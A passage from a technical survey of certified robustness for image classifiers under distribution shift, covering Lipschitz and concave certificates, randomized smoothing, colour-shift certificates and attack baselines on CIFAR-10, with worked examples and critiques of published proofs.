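Sinha and colleagues first tried the method on points in a plane, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle, with an empty ring around the circle. The network had two hidden layers of four and two units, and λ was 2. With ELUs, this made the inner problem concave over the training data. About 70% of the points were inside the circle, so an adversary gained most by pushing inner points outwards, and a robust boundary should lie far out in the empty ring. Ordinary training and a standard adversarial method gave lopsided boundaries. The new method moved the boundary farther out, and the boundary was evenly round with ELUs but remained uneven with ReLUs, for which there is no guarantee.

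On the MNIST handwritten digits, they used a convolutional network with ELUs and a λ of about 0.37. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. All the methods they compared, including ordinary training, had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test digits. When attacks made small changes to the digits, the new method made fewer errors than ordinary training and three other adversarial methods. When the changes were large, it did worse than the other adversarial methods.

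In both experiments the certificate nearly equalled the worst-case test loss near the achieved level of robustness and exceeded it elsewhere. However, the plotted certificates omit the error term. For the other 2% of images, the search may also have stopped short of the true maximum. If it did, the computed penalised maximum and the resulting bound would be too low, so the bound would not be a valid certificate.

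Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness. When λ is too small for the inner problem to be concave, they describe their method as a heuristic like other methods. The guarantee also doesn't cover ReLU networks, and it applies to the average loss rather than the accuracy.

### Noise that makes any network smooth

Averaging the loss over random noise can supply the missing smoothness. In *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and average the loss over it. If the original loss lies between 0 and M, they prove that the averaged loss is smooth with S = 2M/σ², whatever the network. The kinks of a ReLU network disappear because averaging blends the slopes on either side. Using the averaged loss in the dual formula gives a certificate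 for ReLU networks.

Yang and colleagues state their bound for a different ball, which measures the distance from the source inputs to the target inputs *after* noise is added. The noise then uses up part of the radius. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a Euclidean distance of 5.5. Their proof also treats the noise as independent of the source image paired with each noisy input, but this need not hold for an optimal coupling.

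The bound can fail as a result. In one dimension, suppose the source is Gaussian with variance 1, the noise has variance 0.5, and the target before noise is Gaussian with the same mean as the source but variance 0.5. Adding the noise makes the target identical to the source, so the noisy target lies in every such ball. But the published formula subtracts at least 0.5λ for the noise. With a loss between 0 and 1, a squared radius of 0.1 and λ = 3, the supposed upper bound is at most 0.3 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.2, below any possible loss. Measuring the radius before adding the noise, as was done two paragraphs earlier, avoids the problem.

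The smoothness constant is also large. At σ = 0.1, the lemma guarantees a concave inner problem only for λ above M/σ² = 100M, while the experiments used λ between 0.25 and 5. The inner problem may still have been concave at those values, but the lemma doesn't show it.

The method performed well in experiments, though these measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained by this method with λ = 1.5 had 66.93% accuracy under a 20-step attack limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.92 per image, compared with 50.43% for TRADES, the best of the five competing methods. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 45.89% and 34.90%. The network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 85.44%, about 6 points below that of the most accurate competitor, which had less than 1% accuracy under attack.

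### Replacing the straight line with a curve

The Lipschitz bound assumes that the loss could go on rising at its steepest rate for any distance. Many losses level off. Chu's *concave certificates* use this by recording how much the loss can rise within each distance. The *growth-rate function* of an example z is

Δ(z, t) = the largest rise in the loss that a move of length t or less can cause, starting from z

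Let Δmax(t) be the highest value of Δ(z, t) among the examples in the sample. Its *least concave majorant* C is the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below it, like a string stretched over the top of the graph. For W1, Chu proves that

worst-case loss − average loss on the sample ≤ C(ε)

A move of length d raises the loss by at most Δmax(d), which is at most C(d), so the average rise is at most the average of C(d) over the coupling. Since C is concave, this average is at most C(average d) by Jensen's inequality, and that is at most C(ε) because C never decreases. For other finite p, the same argument works with d^p in place of d. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant L, then Δmax(t) ≤ Lt, so the result includes the Lipschitz bound as a special case. The result does not require a finite L or a differentiable loss.

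The certificate therefore applies even to the zero-one loss. In the example of ten photographs with 90% accuracy, the distances to misclassification run from 0 to 1.5 stops. The nearest correctly classified photograph is 0.1 stops from an error, so Δmax is 0 below 0.1 and 1 from there on. The string over this graph rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.1, then stays flat. At a radius of 0.05 it allows the error rate to rise by 0.5, which certifies an accuracy of 40%. This is lower than the exact worst-case accuracy of 63.3% because the certificate treats every correctly classified photograph as if it were only 0.1 stops from an error.

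Chu also gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which shows how much the certificate could overstate the damage. For each example separately, an adversary can move a share ε/u of the example's mass a distance u, for any u of at least ε, so the average move is ε and the expected rise in loss is (ε/u) × Δ(z, u). The best choice of u gives the *least star-shaped majorant* of the example's growth-rate function, which is the lowest curve on or above it whose ratio to the distance t never increases as t grows. Averaging over the examples gives a rise that some distribution in the ball produces. For the ten photographs at a radius of 0.05, the error rate rises by 0.133, so the worst-case accuracy is at most 76.7%. This bound moves every photograph the same average distance, whereas the true worst-case adversary moves only the most fragile ones.

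### A score that can be calculated layer by layer

For a large network, finding the growth-rate function is as hard as finding the worst attack. Chu therefore replaces it with an *adversarial score*, which is any concave, non-decreasing function F such that moving any input a distance t changes the output by at most F(t). Scores can be combined across layers, as Lipschitz constants can. If one layer has score F and the next has score G, the two together have score G(F(t)).

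The gain comes from layers that saturate. With distance measured as the largest change in any coordinate, tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its score for an input change of t is 2 × tanh(t/2), which never exceeds 2 because the output always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a network has two linear layers that can each stretch distances tenfold, each followed by tanh. For an input change of 0.1, the Lipschitz bound on the output change is 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10. The score is 1 after the first linear layer, 0.92 after the first tanh, 9.2 after the second linear layer and 2.0 after the second tanh. Chu derives similar scores for sigmoid, softmax and normalization layers, and for attention layers with bounded inputs.

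A linear layer or a ReLU has no such ceiling, and its score equals its Lipschitz bound, a straight line. For a plain ReLU network, the method therefore returns the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For tanh, the method helps little when the change is small enough to stay on the nearly straight part of the curve.

Chu compared three measures of sensitivity, the score, the Lipschitz bound and the *gradient estimate*, on a regression task. A network with two layers of 16 tanh units predicted the travel time to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 road junctions. At every radius tested, up to 0.001, the score was below the Lipschitz bound, and it levelled off as the radius grew. The gradient estimate, which for W2 is the radius times the root-mean-square slope of the loss at the data points, fluctuated more than the score during training. The experiment demonstrates the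 principle, but the network is tiny and has only two inputs, so it doesn't show how tight the score would be for an image classifier.

The gradient estimate is the same kind of first-order approximation that Bai and colleagues used, so it is not a bound. In the invented example above, where the loss was 0.1 + 0.2t + 0.5t², the slope at t = 0 is 0.2. At a radius of 0.5, the gradient estimate of the worst-case loss is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, but the true value is 0.325. For the zero-one loss, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so the estimate would predict no drop in accuracy at any radius.

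### From a bound on the loss to a bound on accuracy

To get from cross-entropy to accuracy, one needs to know the least that an error can cost. When a model gives a wrong answer, some other label has a probability at least as high as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most one half. The cross-entropy of an error is therefore at least log 2, or about 0.693. A correct answer never costs less than zero. So for every example,

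zero-one loss ≤ cross-entropy / log 2

Averaging over any distribution Q preserves this, and so does taking the worst Q in the ball:

worst-case error rate ≤ worst-case cross-entropy / log 2

In the first example of this section, the average cross-entropy was at most 0.2 within half a stop. The error rate within that range is therefore at most 0.2/0.693 = 28.9%, so the certified accuracy is 71.1%. The certified accuracy falls to zero when the bound on cross-entropy reaches 0.693.

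Dividing cross-entropy by log 2 can give a loose bound on the error rate. A model that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 makes no errors, but its cross-entropy is 0.511, so the bound is 73.7%. Confident errors also loosen the bound. If the correct label has a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy is 4.6, so one such error adds as much to the bound as 6.6 errors where the correct label has a probability just under 0.5. Any loss that is at least 1 on every error can replace cross-entropy divided by log 2. One example is the ramp loss, which avoids the extra penalty for confident errors.

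### Why a lower worst-case loss need not mean a more robust model

Le and colleagues prove that choosing whichever of two models has the lower worst-case cross-entropy can be a serious mistake, even when the worst-case values are exact.

Their first theorem identifies the losses that always rank models correctly. Fix any p and require that, for every finite dataset, every radius and every pair of models, the model with the higher worst-case loss is the one with the lower worst-case accuracy. The only losses that satisfy this have the form

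b(y) + a × zero-one loss

with a positive constant a and an offset b(y) that depends only on the correct label. The offset does no harm because label-preserving transport cannot change how often each label occurs. Any other loss will misrank some pair.

The proof uses differences in loss between equally correct answers. Suppose model A always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, so its average cross-entropy is 0.511. Model B gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 95% of the data and 0.4 on the remaining 5%, where it is wrong. B's average cross-entropy is only 0.055, although it makes errors and A does not. This cannot happen with the zero-one loss, which is zero for every correct answer, however confident the model is.

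The second theorem shows how severe the misranking can be. It applies to any loss function for which the loss on some correct answers is at least as high as the lowest loss on errors, or comes arbitrarily close to it. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss in two-class problems and the DLR loss used in attacks all meet this condition. For every positive radius, there is a dataset and a pair of models where the first model has a worst-case accuracy of 100% and the second has almost 0%, yet the second has the lower worst-case loss.

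Worst-case cross-entropy can favour a model that is always wrong over one that is always right. Suppose there are ten labels, every photograph shows a cup, and two models ignore their input. Model A gives "cup" a probability of 0.11 and each of the other nine labels slightly less than 0.1, so it is always right, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. Model B gives "cup" 0.49 and "tie" 0.51, so it is always wrong, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Moving the data cannot change either model's answers, so Model B has the lower worst-case cross-entropy at every radius.

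Both theorems allow any scoring function and any finite dataset, so they prove that misranking is possible but not that it is common. Le and colleagues looked for it in trained networks by comparing one ResNet-18 with eight other models on the CIFAR-10 test set, using the attack from the previous section to estimate the worst cases. One of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 under W1, W2 and W-infinity. For each of the eight pairs, they also found one unaltered test image that one model misclassified with lower cross-entropy than the other model had when classifying it correctly. They chose these images to show misranking, so the images are weak evidence of typical behaviour.

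The conversion from loss to accuracy is still valid, because that inequality concerns one model at a time. For model A above, it bounds the error rate at 2.21/0.693, or 319%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. For model B the bound is 103%, and the actual error rate is 100%. Both bounds hold, but they overstate the error by very different amounts, so we can't tell from them which model makes fewer errors. An engineer who needs a guarantee of 70% accuracy has good reason to choose a network with a certified accuracy of 71% over one with 60%, but the second may still be more accurate on every distribution in the ball.

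## Certificates from adding noise to the input

The Lipschitz certificates in the previous section bound a surrogate loss. Kumar and colleagues bound accuracy directly by changing the model instead of the loss. Their *randomized model* adds noise to an input x, passes this single noisy copy to an ordinary network and returns the network's prediction. The noise can be Gaussian noise on the pixels or a random change of brightness or colour. The distribution of the noisy copy is the *smoothing distribution* S(x).

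Let h(x, y) be 1 if the network is right on x and 0 if it is wrong. The randomized model's accuracy on the pair (x, y) is the probability that the network is right on a noisy copy:

h̄(x, y) = E[ h(x′, y) ], for x′ drawn from S(x)

While h jumps at the decision boundary, h̄ changes gradually, because a small move of x changes S(x) only a little. To measure how little, we need a function ψ that is concave, never decreases, and satisfies

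TV( S(x₁), S(x₂) ) ≤ ψ( dX(x₁, x₂) )

for any two inputs at a finite distance. Kumar and colleagues then prove that, for every Q within a W1 distance ε of P under the label-preserving metric,

| accuracy under Q − accuracy under P | ≤ ψ(ε)

Both accuracies are those of the randomized model. The certified accuracy is therefore its accuracy on the source minus ψ(ε).

### The proof

1. Take a coupling of P and Q with an average distance of at most ε. It pairs each source example (x₁, y₁) with a target example (x₂, y₂), so the difference in accuracy is the average of h̄(x₁, y₁) − h̄(x₂, y₂) over the pairs.
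2. The average distance is finite, so the two labels in a pair agree with probability 1. Call the shared label y. Both terms now average the same function, g(x′) = h(x′, y), over two different noise distributions.
3. The values of g lie between 0 and 1. The two averages differ most if g is 1 wherever S(x₁) has the higher density and 0 everywhere else, and the difference is then exactly the total variation between S(x₁) and S(x₂). So no pair contributes more than ψ(dX(x₁, x₂)).
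4. Since ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds the average of ψ(distance) by ψ(average distance). This is at most ψ(ε), because ψ never decreases.

Each assumption has a specific job. If the labels in a pair could differ, step 2 would compare the probability of answering "cup" with the probability of answering "tie", and these can differ by any amount even when the inputs are identical. Concavity deals with uneven shifts, in which a few examples move far and the rest stay still. (One sentence in the published version calls ψ convex, but this is a slip, since the proof requires the opposite.)

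The proof assumes nothing about the network except that h lies between 0 and 1. The network can therefore have any architecture and any weights, and its owner can keep both secret. The proof also covers scoring that gives partial credit.

Without noise, the smoothing distribution at each input would be a single point, so the total variation between the distributions at two different inputs would be 1, however close the inputs are. The lowest concave function above this jump is 1 at every positive distance, so the theorem would certify an accuracy of zero.

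### ψ for Gaussian and uniform noise

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate, and Euclidean distance between inputs, the total variation has an exact formula. The noise is the same in all directions, so only the length of the move matters, and the problem is really one-dimensional. Two bell curves whose centres are r apart cross halfway between them. The event that distinguishes them best is falling on one side of this crossing point. Its probability is Φ(r/2σ) under one curve and Φ(−r/2σ) under the other, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The difference is

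ψ(r) = 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1 = erf( r / (2√2 σ) )

where erf is the error function, which standard software provides.

For uniform noise, each coordinate moves by a random amount between 0 and a, so the noisy copies of an input fill a box with sides of length a. If we shift the box by θᵢ along coordinate i, the share that still overlaps the original box is the product of the factors 1 − |θᵢ|/a. This product is at least 1 minus the sum of |θᵢ|/a. If distance is the sum of the changes to the coordinates, then

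ψ(r) = min(r/a, 1)

The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, that each kind of noise allows. The uniform noise has a = 1.73, so it has the same standard deviation per coordinate as the Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.

| W1 radius | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Uniform, a = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 38.3 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
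| 1 | 68.3 | 38.3 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 95.4 | 68.3 | 100 |

When only one number varies, such as exposure in stops, the two distances are equal, so the columns can be compared directly. In that case, uniform noise gives the better guarantee at radii up to about 1.5.

The Gaussian ψ starts with a slope of about 0.4/σ and flattens out. The error rate of the randomized model on a single example therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant, although the zero-one loss itself has none. The last step of the proof also underlies Chu's concave certificates. Here, ψ limits how much the averaged loss can rise. This limit depends only on the noise, so there is no need to analyse the network.

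The number of pixels doesn't appear in ψ, but it affects the distance. Brightening every value of a small colour image by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 5.5, where pixel noise with σ = 0.5 gives no guarantee. To certify changes of light, Kumar and colleagues instead add the noise to the brightness or colour setting and measure distance on the same scale.

### A worked certificate

Suppose the randomized model changes the exposure of each photograph by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 stops, and suppose it is right on 80% of the source photographs. For a W1 radius of 0.25 stops, r/2σ is 0.25, and

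ψ(0.25) = 2Φ(0.25) − 1 = 2 × 0.5987 − 1 = 0.197

The model therefore keeps an accuracy of at least 80 − 19.7 = 60.3% on every target distribution within a quarter of a stop.

The 80% is an estimate, so the certificate has to allow for sampling error. Kumar and colleagues draw an example from the source, add noise once, record whether the network is right, and repeat this n times. The trials are independent, and each succeeds with probability exactly equal to the accuracy of the randomized model, because both the example and the noise are drawn at random. The number of right answers therefore has a binomial distribution, and the *Clopper-Pearson method* gives a lower confidence bound without approximation. With 8,000 right answers out of 10,000, the 99.9% lower bound is the accuracy at which a score of 8,000 or more would have a probability of 0.1%. This is 78.7%, so the certified accuracy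 falls to 59.0%. Hoeffding's inequality would subtract 1.9 points from the measured accuracy where Clopper-Pearson subtracts 1.3, but it also works when answers can earn partial credit.

The trials must be independent, so each needs a new example. Kumar and colleagues report using 100,000 samples, ten times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 test set. If they reused images with fresh noise, the results for each image are correlated, and the binomial formula overstates how precisely the test measures accuracy on new images. The effect is small. At a measured accuracy of 80%, 100,000 independent trials give a lower bound of 79.6%, which would be too high by at most about 0.9 points.

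### From transport distance to total variation

The theorem can also be read as adding noise to the data while keeping the network fixed, because the randomized model's accuracy on P equals the plain network's accuracy on a noisy version of P. Steps 2 to 4 of the proof show that the noisy versions of P and Q are within a total variation distance of ψ(ε), and any model's accuracy differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. Adding noise therefore converts a bound on W1, which alone does not limit the change in accuracy, into a bound on total variation, which limits it for every model.

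This works even when P and Q share no points. Gaussian smoothing gives any distribution a smooth density that is positive everywhere, so any two smoothed distributions overlap. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) relies on the same effect for models that generate images.

In the earlier example of two parallel line segments 0.001 apart, the total variation was 1. After adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, it is 0.0008, so the randomized model's accuracy on the two distributions can differ by at most 0.08 percentage points. Both accuracies can still be low. For example, if a classifier is right only at points exactly on the first segment, its randomized version is almost always wrong on both distributions, because noise moves practically every point off that segment. Both accuracies are high only if the network classifies noisy inputs accurately.

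### One noisy copy or a vote over thousands

Kumar and colleagues adapted the idea from *randomized smoothing*, a method for certifying single predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run a network on many noisy copies of an input and return the most common answer. If the network gives that answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, they prove that the vote stays the same for every input within a Euclidean distance of

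R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the radius is 0.42. No larger radius is possible without further knowledge of the network, because some network with the same p changes its vote just beyond R.

Estimating p precisely enough takes many copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies of each image to pick the winning label and another 100,000 to certify it. On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer network, this took 15 seconds per image, or about 42 hours for the 10,000 test images. Kumar and colleagues report certifying a whole distribution in 25 seconds, with a network of the same depth and the same type of graphics card. They need only one copy of each example because they certify an average, in which the errors of individual noisy answers cancel out.

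The vote comes with a certified radius for each photograph, whereas Kumar and colleagues' certificate guarantees nothing about any single photograph. Their model may give different answers when someone submits the same photograph twice. The vote can also be more accurate. If the network is right on 80% of the noisy copies of every photograph, the vote is right on every photograph, but the one-copy model is right only 80% of the time.

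A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the distance to misclassification, so one can put the radii of the test images into the knapsack calculation from the section on worst-case accuracy and obtain a W1 certificate for the voting classifier. Kumar and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that per-input techniques "cannot be extended to certify under distribution shifts", on the grounds that a shift may move some inputs much farther than others. In the example where the network is right on 80% of the copies of every photograph, an adversary with a W1 budget of 0.25 could move at most 0.25/0.42 = 59% of the mass beyond its radius. The voting classifier's certified accuracy is then 41%, compared with 60.3% for the one-copy model. If the network is right on 99.9% of the copies, the voting classifier has the higher certified accuracy, at about 84% compared with 80%. The real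 obstacle is the amount of computation, because the voting classifier needs many passes through the network for each photograph, both in certification and in use.

### What the noise costs

The guarantee applies only to the randomized model, so a network that is certified with noise and then run without it, perhaps because it scores better on clean photographs, has no guarantee. The noise also has to be fresh for every input. The proof assumes that S(x) depends only on x, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can predict the noise before choosing an alteration.

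Adding more noise removes more detail from the input, which lowers accuracy, but it also lowers ψ. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' voting classifiers had an accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. If a one-copy model had the same accuracies (they would probably be lower), then at a W1 radius of 0.25, ψ would subtract 38.3, 19.7 and 9.9 points, leaving certified accuracies of about 29%, 37% and 34%. The middle noise level is best at this radius, and a larger radius would favour more noise.

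Training can recover some of the accuracy lost to noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every noisy copy of an image is far from the original, so a network trained only on clean photographs has not been trained on anything like the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore train with noise at the same level. They also point out that larger images tolerate more noise per pixel before their content becomes unrecognizable. The theorem holds for any training method, but the accuracy from which it subtracts ψ depends on how the network was trained.

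### Inputs that are safer than ψ assumes

ψ depends only on the noise and the distance, so it charges the same amount for moving an input on which the network is nearly always right as for one on which it is often wrong. The true risk is very different. The argument of Cohen and colleagues shows that if the network is right on a share p of the noisy copies of an input, then after a move of length r it is still right on at least

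Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

The least favourable network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. For σ = 0.5 and a move of 0.25, the formula gives these values:

| Right answers on noisy copies | Guaranteed after the move | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.9% | 19.1 points |
| 59.9% | 40.1% | 19.7 points |
| 80% | 63.4% | 16.6 points |
| 90% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 points |

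ψ(0.25) is the largest loss for any p. It is therefore the best bound that holds for every network and every source distribution, but it is pessimistic for a network that handles noise well.

Two networks with the same average of p over the source get the same certificate, but their accuracy can fall by very different amounts. Suppose 80% of all photographs show cups, and a network answers "cup" to everything. Its accuracy is 80%, and label-preserving transport can't change that at any radius, yet the certificate at radius 0.25 is still 60.3%. Now take a second network that is practically always right on 40% of the photographs and right on two thirds of the noisy copies of the others, which also averages 80%. An adversary can leave the 40% unchanged and move each of the other photographs by 0.417, which averages 0.25 over all photographs. Accuracy on the moved photographs can then fall to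 34.4%, and overall accuracy to 60.6%, just above the certified 60.3%.

Telling the two networks apart requires estimating p for individual test images, which takes many noisy copies of each. The dual formula could then combine the separate limits into one certificate for the W1 ball. Once deployed, the model would still need only one noisy copy per input, so the extra computation would be done only once. The certificate would still be somewhat loose, because any method that uses only the network's outputs under noise must account for every network that would have given the same outputs. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) defines the resulting gap to a perfect certificate and considers certificates that use outputs under several kinds of noise.

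No published work seems to have tightened the W1 bound itself in this way. The closest result limits how far each input can move. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, want a cheap test that decides whether to trust a prediction, with a guarantee on how often, on average, it approves one that an attacker has changed. On ImageNet, they allowed such approvals for at most 5% of inputs. Their test approved 56.11% of predictions and needed one pass through the network, while randomized smoothing certified 70.06% and needed 1,950 passes. (Both figures leave out the 50 passes that choose the label.)

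Their proof contains a sharper version of step 4. If the network is wrong on a share e of the noisy copies of an input, it is wrong on at most a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r/σ) after the input moves by up to r. This bound is concave in e, so by Jensen's inequality it also holds for the average error rate, which can be estimated from one noisy copy per example. If σ = 0.5 and each input moves by at most 0.25, an average accuracy of 99% can fall no lower than 96.6%, whereas ψ would certify 79.3%.

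The formula fails for a W1 ball because the adversary can concentrate the movement on some of the photographs. Suppose the network is right on 95% of the noisy copies of a fifth of the photographs and practically always right on the rest, so its average accuracy is again 99%. Moving each photograph in that fifth by 1.25 makes the average movement across all photographs 0.25, and can lower overall accuracy to 83.9%.

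## Certified accuracy of image classifiers under colour shifts, attacks and poisoned data

To certify accuracy under changes of colour and light, Kumar and colleagues add noise to the parameter that controls the change and measure distance in terms of that parameter. Their proof requires the transformations to meet a condition.

### Distance measured by the transformation

Write T(x, θ) for the image x after a transformation with parameter θ, which may be one number or several. A parameter of zero leaves the image alone. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest parameter that turns the first into the second:

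dT(x₁, x₂) = min ‖θ‖ over all θ with T(x₁, θ) = x₂, and ∞ if there is no such θ

The randomized model draws a random parameter δ and classifies T(x, δ). The theorem in the previous section needs a function ψ that limits the total variation between the noisy copies of two images in terms of their distance. Kumar and colleagues get it by requiring that parameters add up when one transformation follows another:

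T(T(x, θ₁), θ₂) = T(x, θ₁ + θ₂)

Suppose x₂ = T(x₁, θ). A noisy copy of x₁ is T(x₁, δ), and a noisy copy of x₂ is T(T(x₁, θ), δ) = T(x₁, θ + δ). Applying the same function to two random parameters can't increase the total variation between them, so the total variation between the noisy copies is at most that between δ and θ + δ. For Gaussian noise, this gives the same ψ as before, with the length of θ in place of the pixel distance.

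Many ordinary edits fail this requirement. Suppose we subtract 0.3 from every pixel, set negative values to zero, and then add 0.3. The parameters, -0.3 and 0.3, sum to zero, but a pixel that started at 0.1 ends at 0.3.

The *colour shift* multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2 to the power of θR, θG and θB, then divides everything by the largest value in the picture so that the maximum is 1. The parameter (1, −1, 0) doubles red and halves green, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The final division scales all three channels equally, so it preserves their ratios and successive shifts add up exactly. It also allows different parameters to produce the same picture. Doubling red alone is (1, 0, 0), but (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) has the same effect and is shorter, so the distance is 0.82 rather than 1.

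### Images that no parameter connects

Two photographs of different cups are infinitely far apart because no colour shift turns one cup into the other. Probability can move only between differently coloured versions of the same picture, so the Wasserstein distance is finite only if the target contains the same scenes as the source in the same proportions. The label-preserving metric similarly requires the same proportions of each class. Two batches of photographs of different cups are therefore infinitely far apart even if they came from the same distribution and were taken in the same light.

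The transformation for brightness and saturation is even more restrictive. It adds (2^θV − 1) times the picture's average brightness to the brightness of every pixel, does the same for saturation with θS, and divides both by the larger of the two new maxima. Kumar and colleagues prove that these parameters add up when they are non-negative. The algebra also works for negative parameters, but these can push the brightness of a dark pixel or the saturation of a greyish one below zero, and resetting that value to zero would break the addition rule.

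For a picture with an average brightness of 0.5 and a maximum of 1, setting θV = 1 and θS = 0 adds 0.5 to each brightness value and then divides the result by 1.5. Black becomes a dark grey of 0.33, white stays white, and saturation falls by a third, so the picture looks washed out. Raising θS strengthens the colours, and the division can then darken the picture. A shift from washed-out photographs to crisp ones would need negative parameters, so its distance is infinite. Under-exposure that halves every brightness value and leaves saturation unchanged is outside this family of colour shifts for almost any picture.

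The published definition of distance leaves a gap for reversed shifts, but the gap is easy to close. Total variation is the same in both directions, so the theorem would still hold if the distance between two images were defined by whichever direction has the smaller parameter.

### Certificates on CIFAR-10

Kumar and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller ResNet-20 on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They applied random transformations during training and varied the amount of noise in both training and the certified model. Each certificate held with 99.9% confidence. The two datasets showed similar trends.

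| Shift | Noise in the certified model | Accuracy subtracted at radius r | Best constant certificate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Gaussian, standard deviation σ for each parameter | 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1 | none |
| Colour | one channel, chosen at random | 0 | 87.1% |
| Hue | rotation by a uniformly random angle | 0 | 87.9% |
| Brightness and saturation | uniform from 0 to a for each parameter | r/a, up to 1 | none |

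For their main comparison, Kumar and colleagues used σ = 10 for colour and a = 12 for brightness and saturation. At σ = 10, doubling the red and halving the green in every image lowers certified accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. At σ = 0.8, the same shift would lower it by 62 points.

Two networks, one trained with random transformations and the other without, classified shifted pictures with no added noise. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of the network trained without transformations. For small shifts it was fairly close to the measured accuracy of the network trained with them, and for hue the two almost coincided.

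The comparison used random shifts, while the certificate covers the worst shift of the same average size. Kumar and colleagues point out that a search for bad shifts could lower the measured accuracies further. It is a real achievement for the certificate to exceed an unprepared network's measured accuracy despite covering the worst case. But for random shifts, much of the practical benefit seems to come from training on transformed pictures, and adding noise when the network is used mainly provides the proof.

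### Constant certificates discard what shifts

Hue is a colour's position on a colour wheel, and a hue shift rotates every pixel's hue by the same angle. If the model first rotates each picture's hues by a random angle, drawn uniformly from the full circle, an earlier shift of 40 degrees, for example, makes no difference, because the total rotation is still uniformly distributed. Noisy copies of the original and shifted pictures therefore have the same distribution, so ψ is zero at every finite distance and the certified accuracy is 87.9% at every radius.

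The random-channel method keeps one of the three colour channels, rescales it so that its maximum is 1, and sets the other two to zero. A colour shift multiplies a whole channel by a constant, which the rescaling removes, so the certificate is the same at every radius.

In both cases the model ignores the information that the shift alters. Random rotation hides the overall hue but preserves differences between pixels, so the network can detect that a cup and its saucer have different colours but not which of them is red. This is useful when colours are unreliable and shapes identify the object, but unsuitable for a model that has to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones. An ordinary ResNet-110 scores about 93% on CIFAR-10, so the loss of accuracy there is roughly 5 or 6 percentage points.

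A certificate can also be constant without noise. Dividing each channel of a picture by its own maximum gives the same result for every colour shift of that picture (provided no channel is entirely black), and it keeps all three channels. A network that always received its pictures in this form would have the same accuracy at every radius.

As σ grows, the effect of Gaussian noise approaches that of picking one channel at random. At σ = 10, the random factors for any two given channels differ more than 700-fold in half of all draws, so one channel is usually much stronger than the others. The model with σ = 10 therefore loses most of the colour information, and ψ is still subtracted from its accuracy. Gaussian noise makes more sense when it is narrow enough to preserve useful colour and the expected shift is small.

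### Attacks with an average budget

For attacks, Kumar and colleagues return to Euclidean pixel distance and Gaussian pixel noise, and the W1 radius limits the average size of the attacker's perturbations. On CIFAR-10, they use ResNet-110 networks that Cohen and colleagues trained with noise.

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues attacked an undefended network. They estimated each picture's distance to misclassification with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard search for the smallest change that causes an error. The attacker alters only the pictures whose estimated distance is below a threshold. Raising the threshold increases both the number of errors and the average change, which gives a curve of accuracy against radius. This is the greedy rule from the knapsack calculation, with estimated distances. To extend the result from the test pictures to the whole distribution, they added a 99%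 confidence margin to the average change.

They also tried an attacker that needs no such margin. If a picture's distance r exceeds the budget γ, this attacker alters it with probability γ/r, so the expected change to every picture is at most γ. Spreading the budget this way is less efficient. For the ten photographs in the earlier example, with γ = 0.1, it lowers the expected accuracy to 63.4%, while the greedy attacker lowers it to 50%.

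The randomized model's certified accuracy was far above the undefended network's accuracy under the threshold attack. This shows that the certificates are non-trivial, but an undefended network is a weak baseline because tiny changes are enough to fool it. A network trained to resist attacks would be a stronger baseline.

Attacking the randomized model itself is more complicated, because the chance that it misclassifies a picture rises gradually with the size of the change. Kumar and colleagues tried 16 sizes of change for each picture, from 1/8 to 2, and kept the largest for which the rise in the error rate, divided by the size, exceeded a threshold. They used 100 noisy copies to choose the size and a fresh 100 to measure the result, so that lucky draws could not exaggerate the attack's success.

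This rule can waste budget. Suppose a change of size 0.5 raises a picture's error rate by 30 points, a change of size 2 raises it by 45, and the threshold is 20 points per unit. Both sizes pass, so the attacker picks 2 and uses another 1.5 units to gain 15 points, only 10 per unit. The dual formula for the worst case instead maximizes the gain minus 20 points per unit, which gives a size of 0.5. The randomized model's measured accuracy under attack is therefore probably above its true worst-case accuracy.

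### Networks trained on poisoned data

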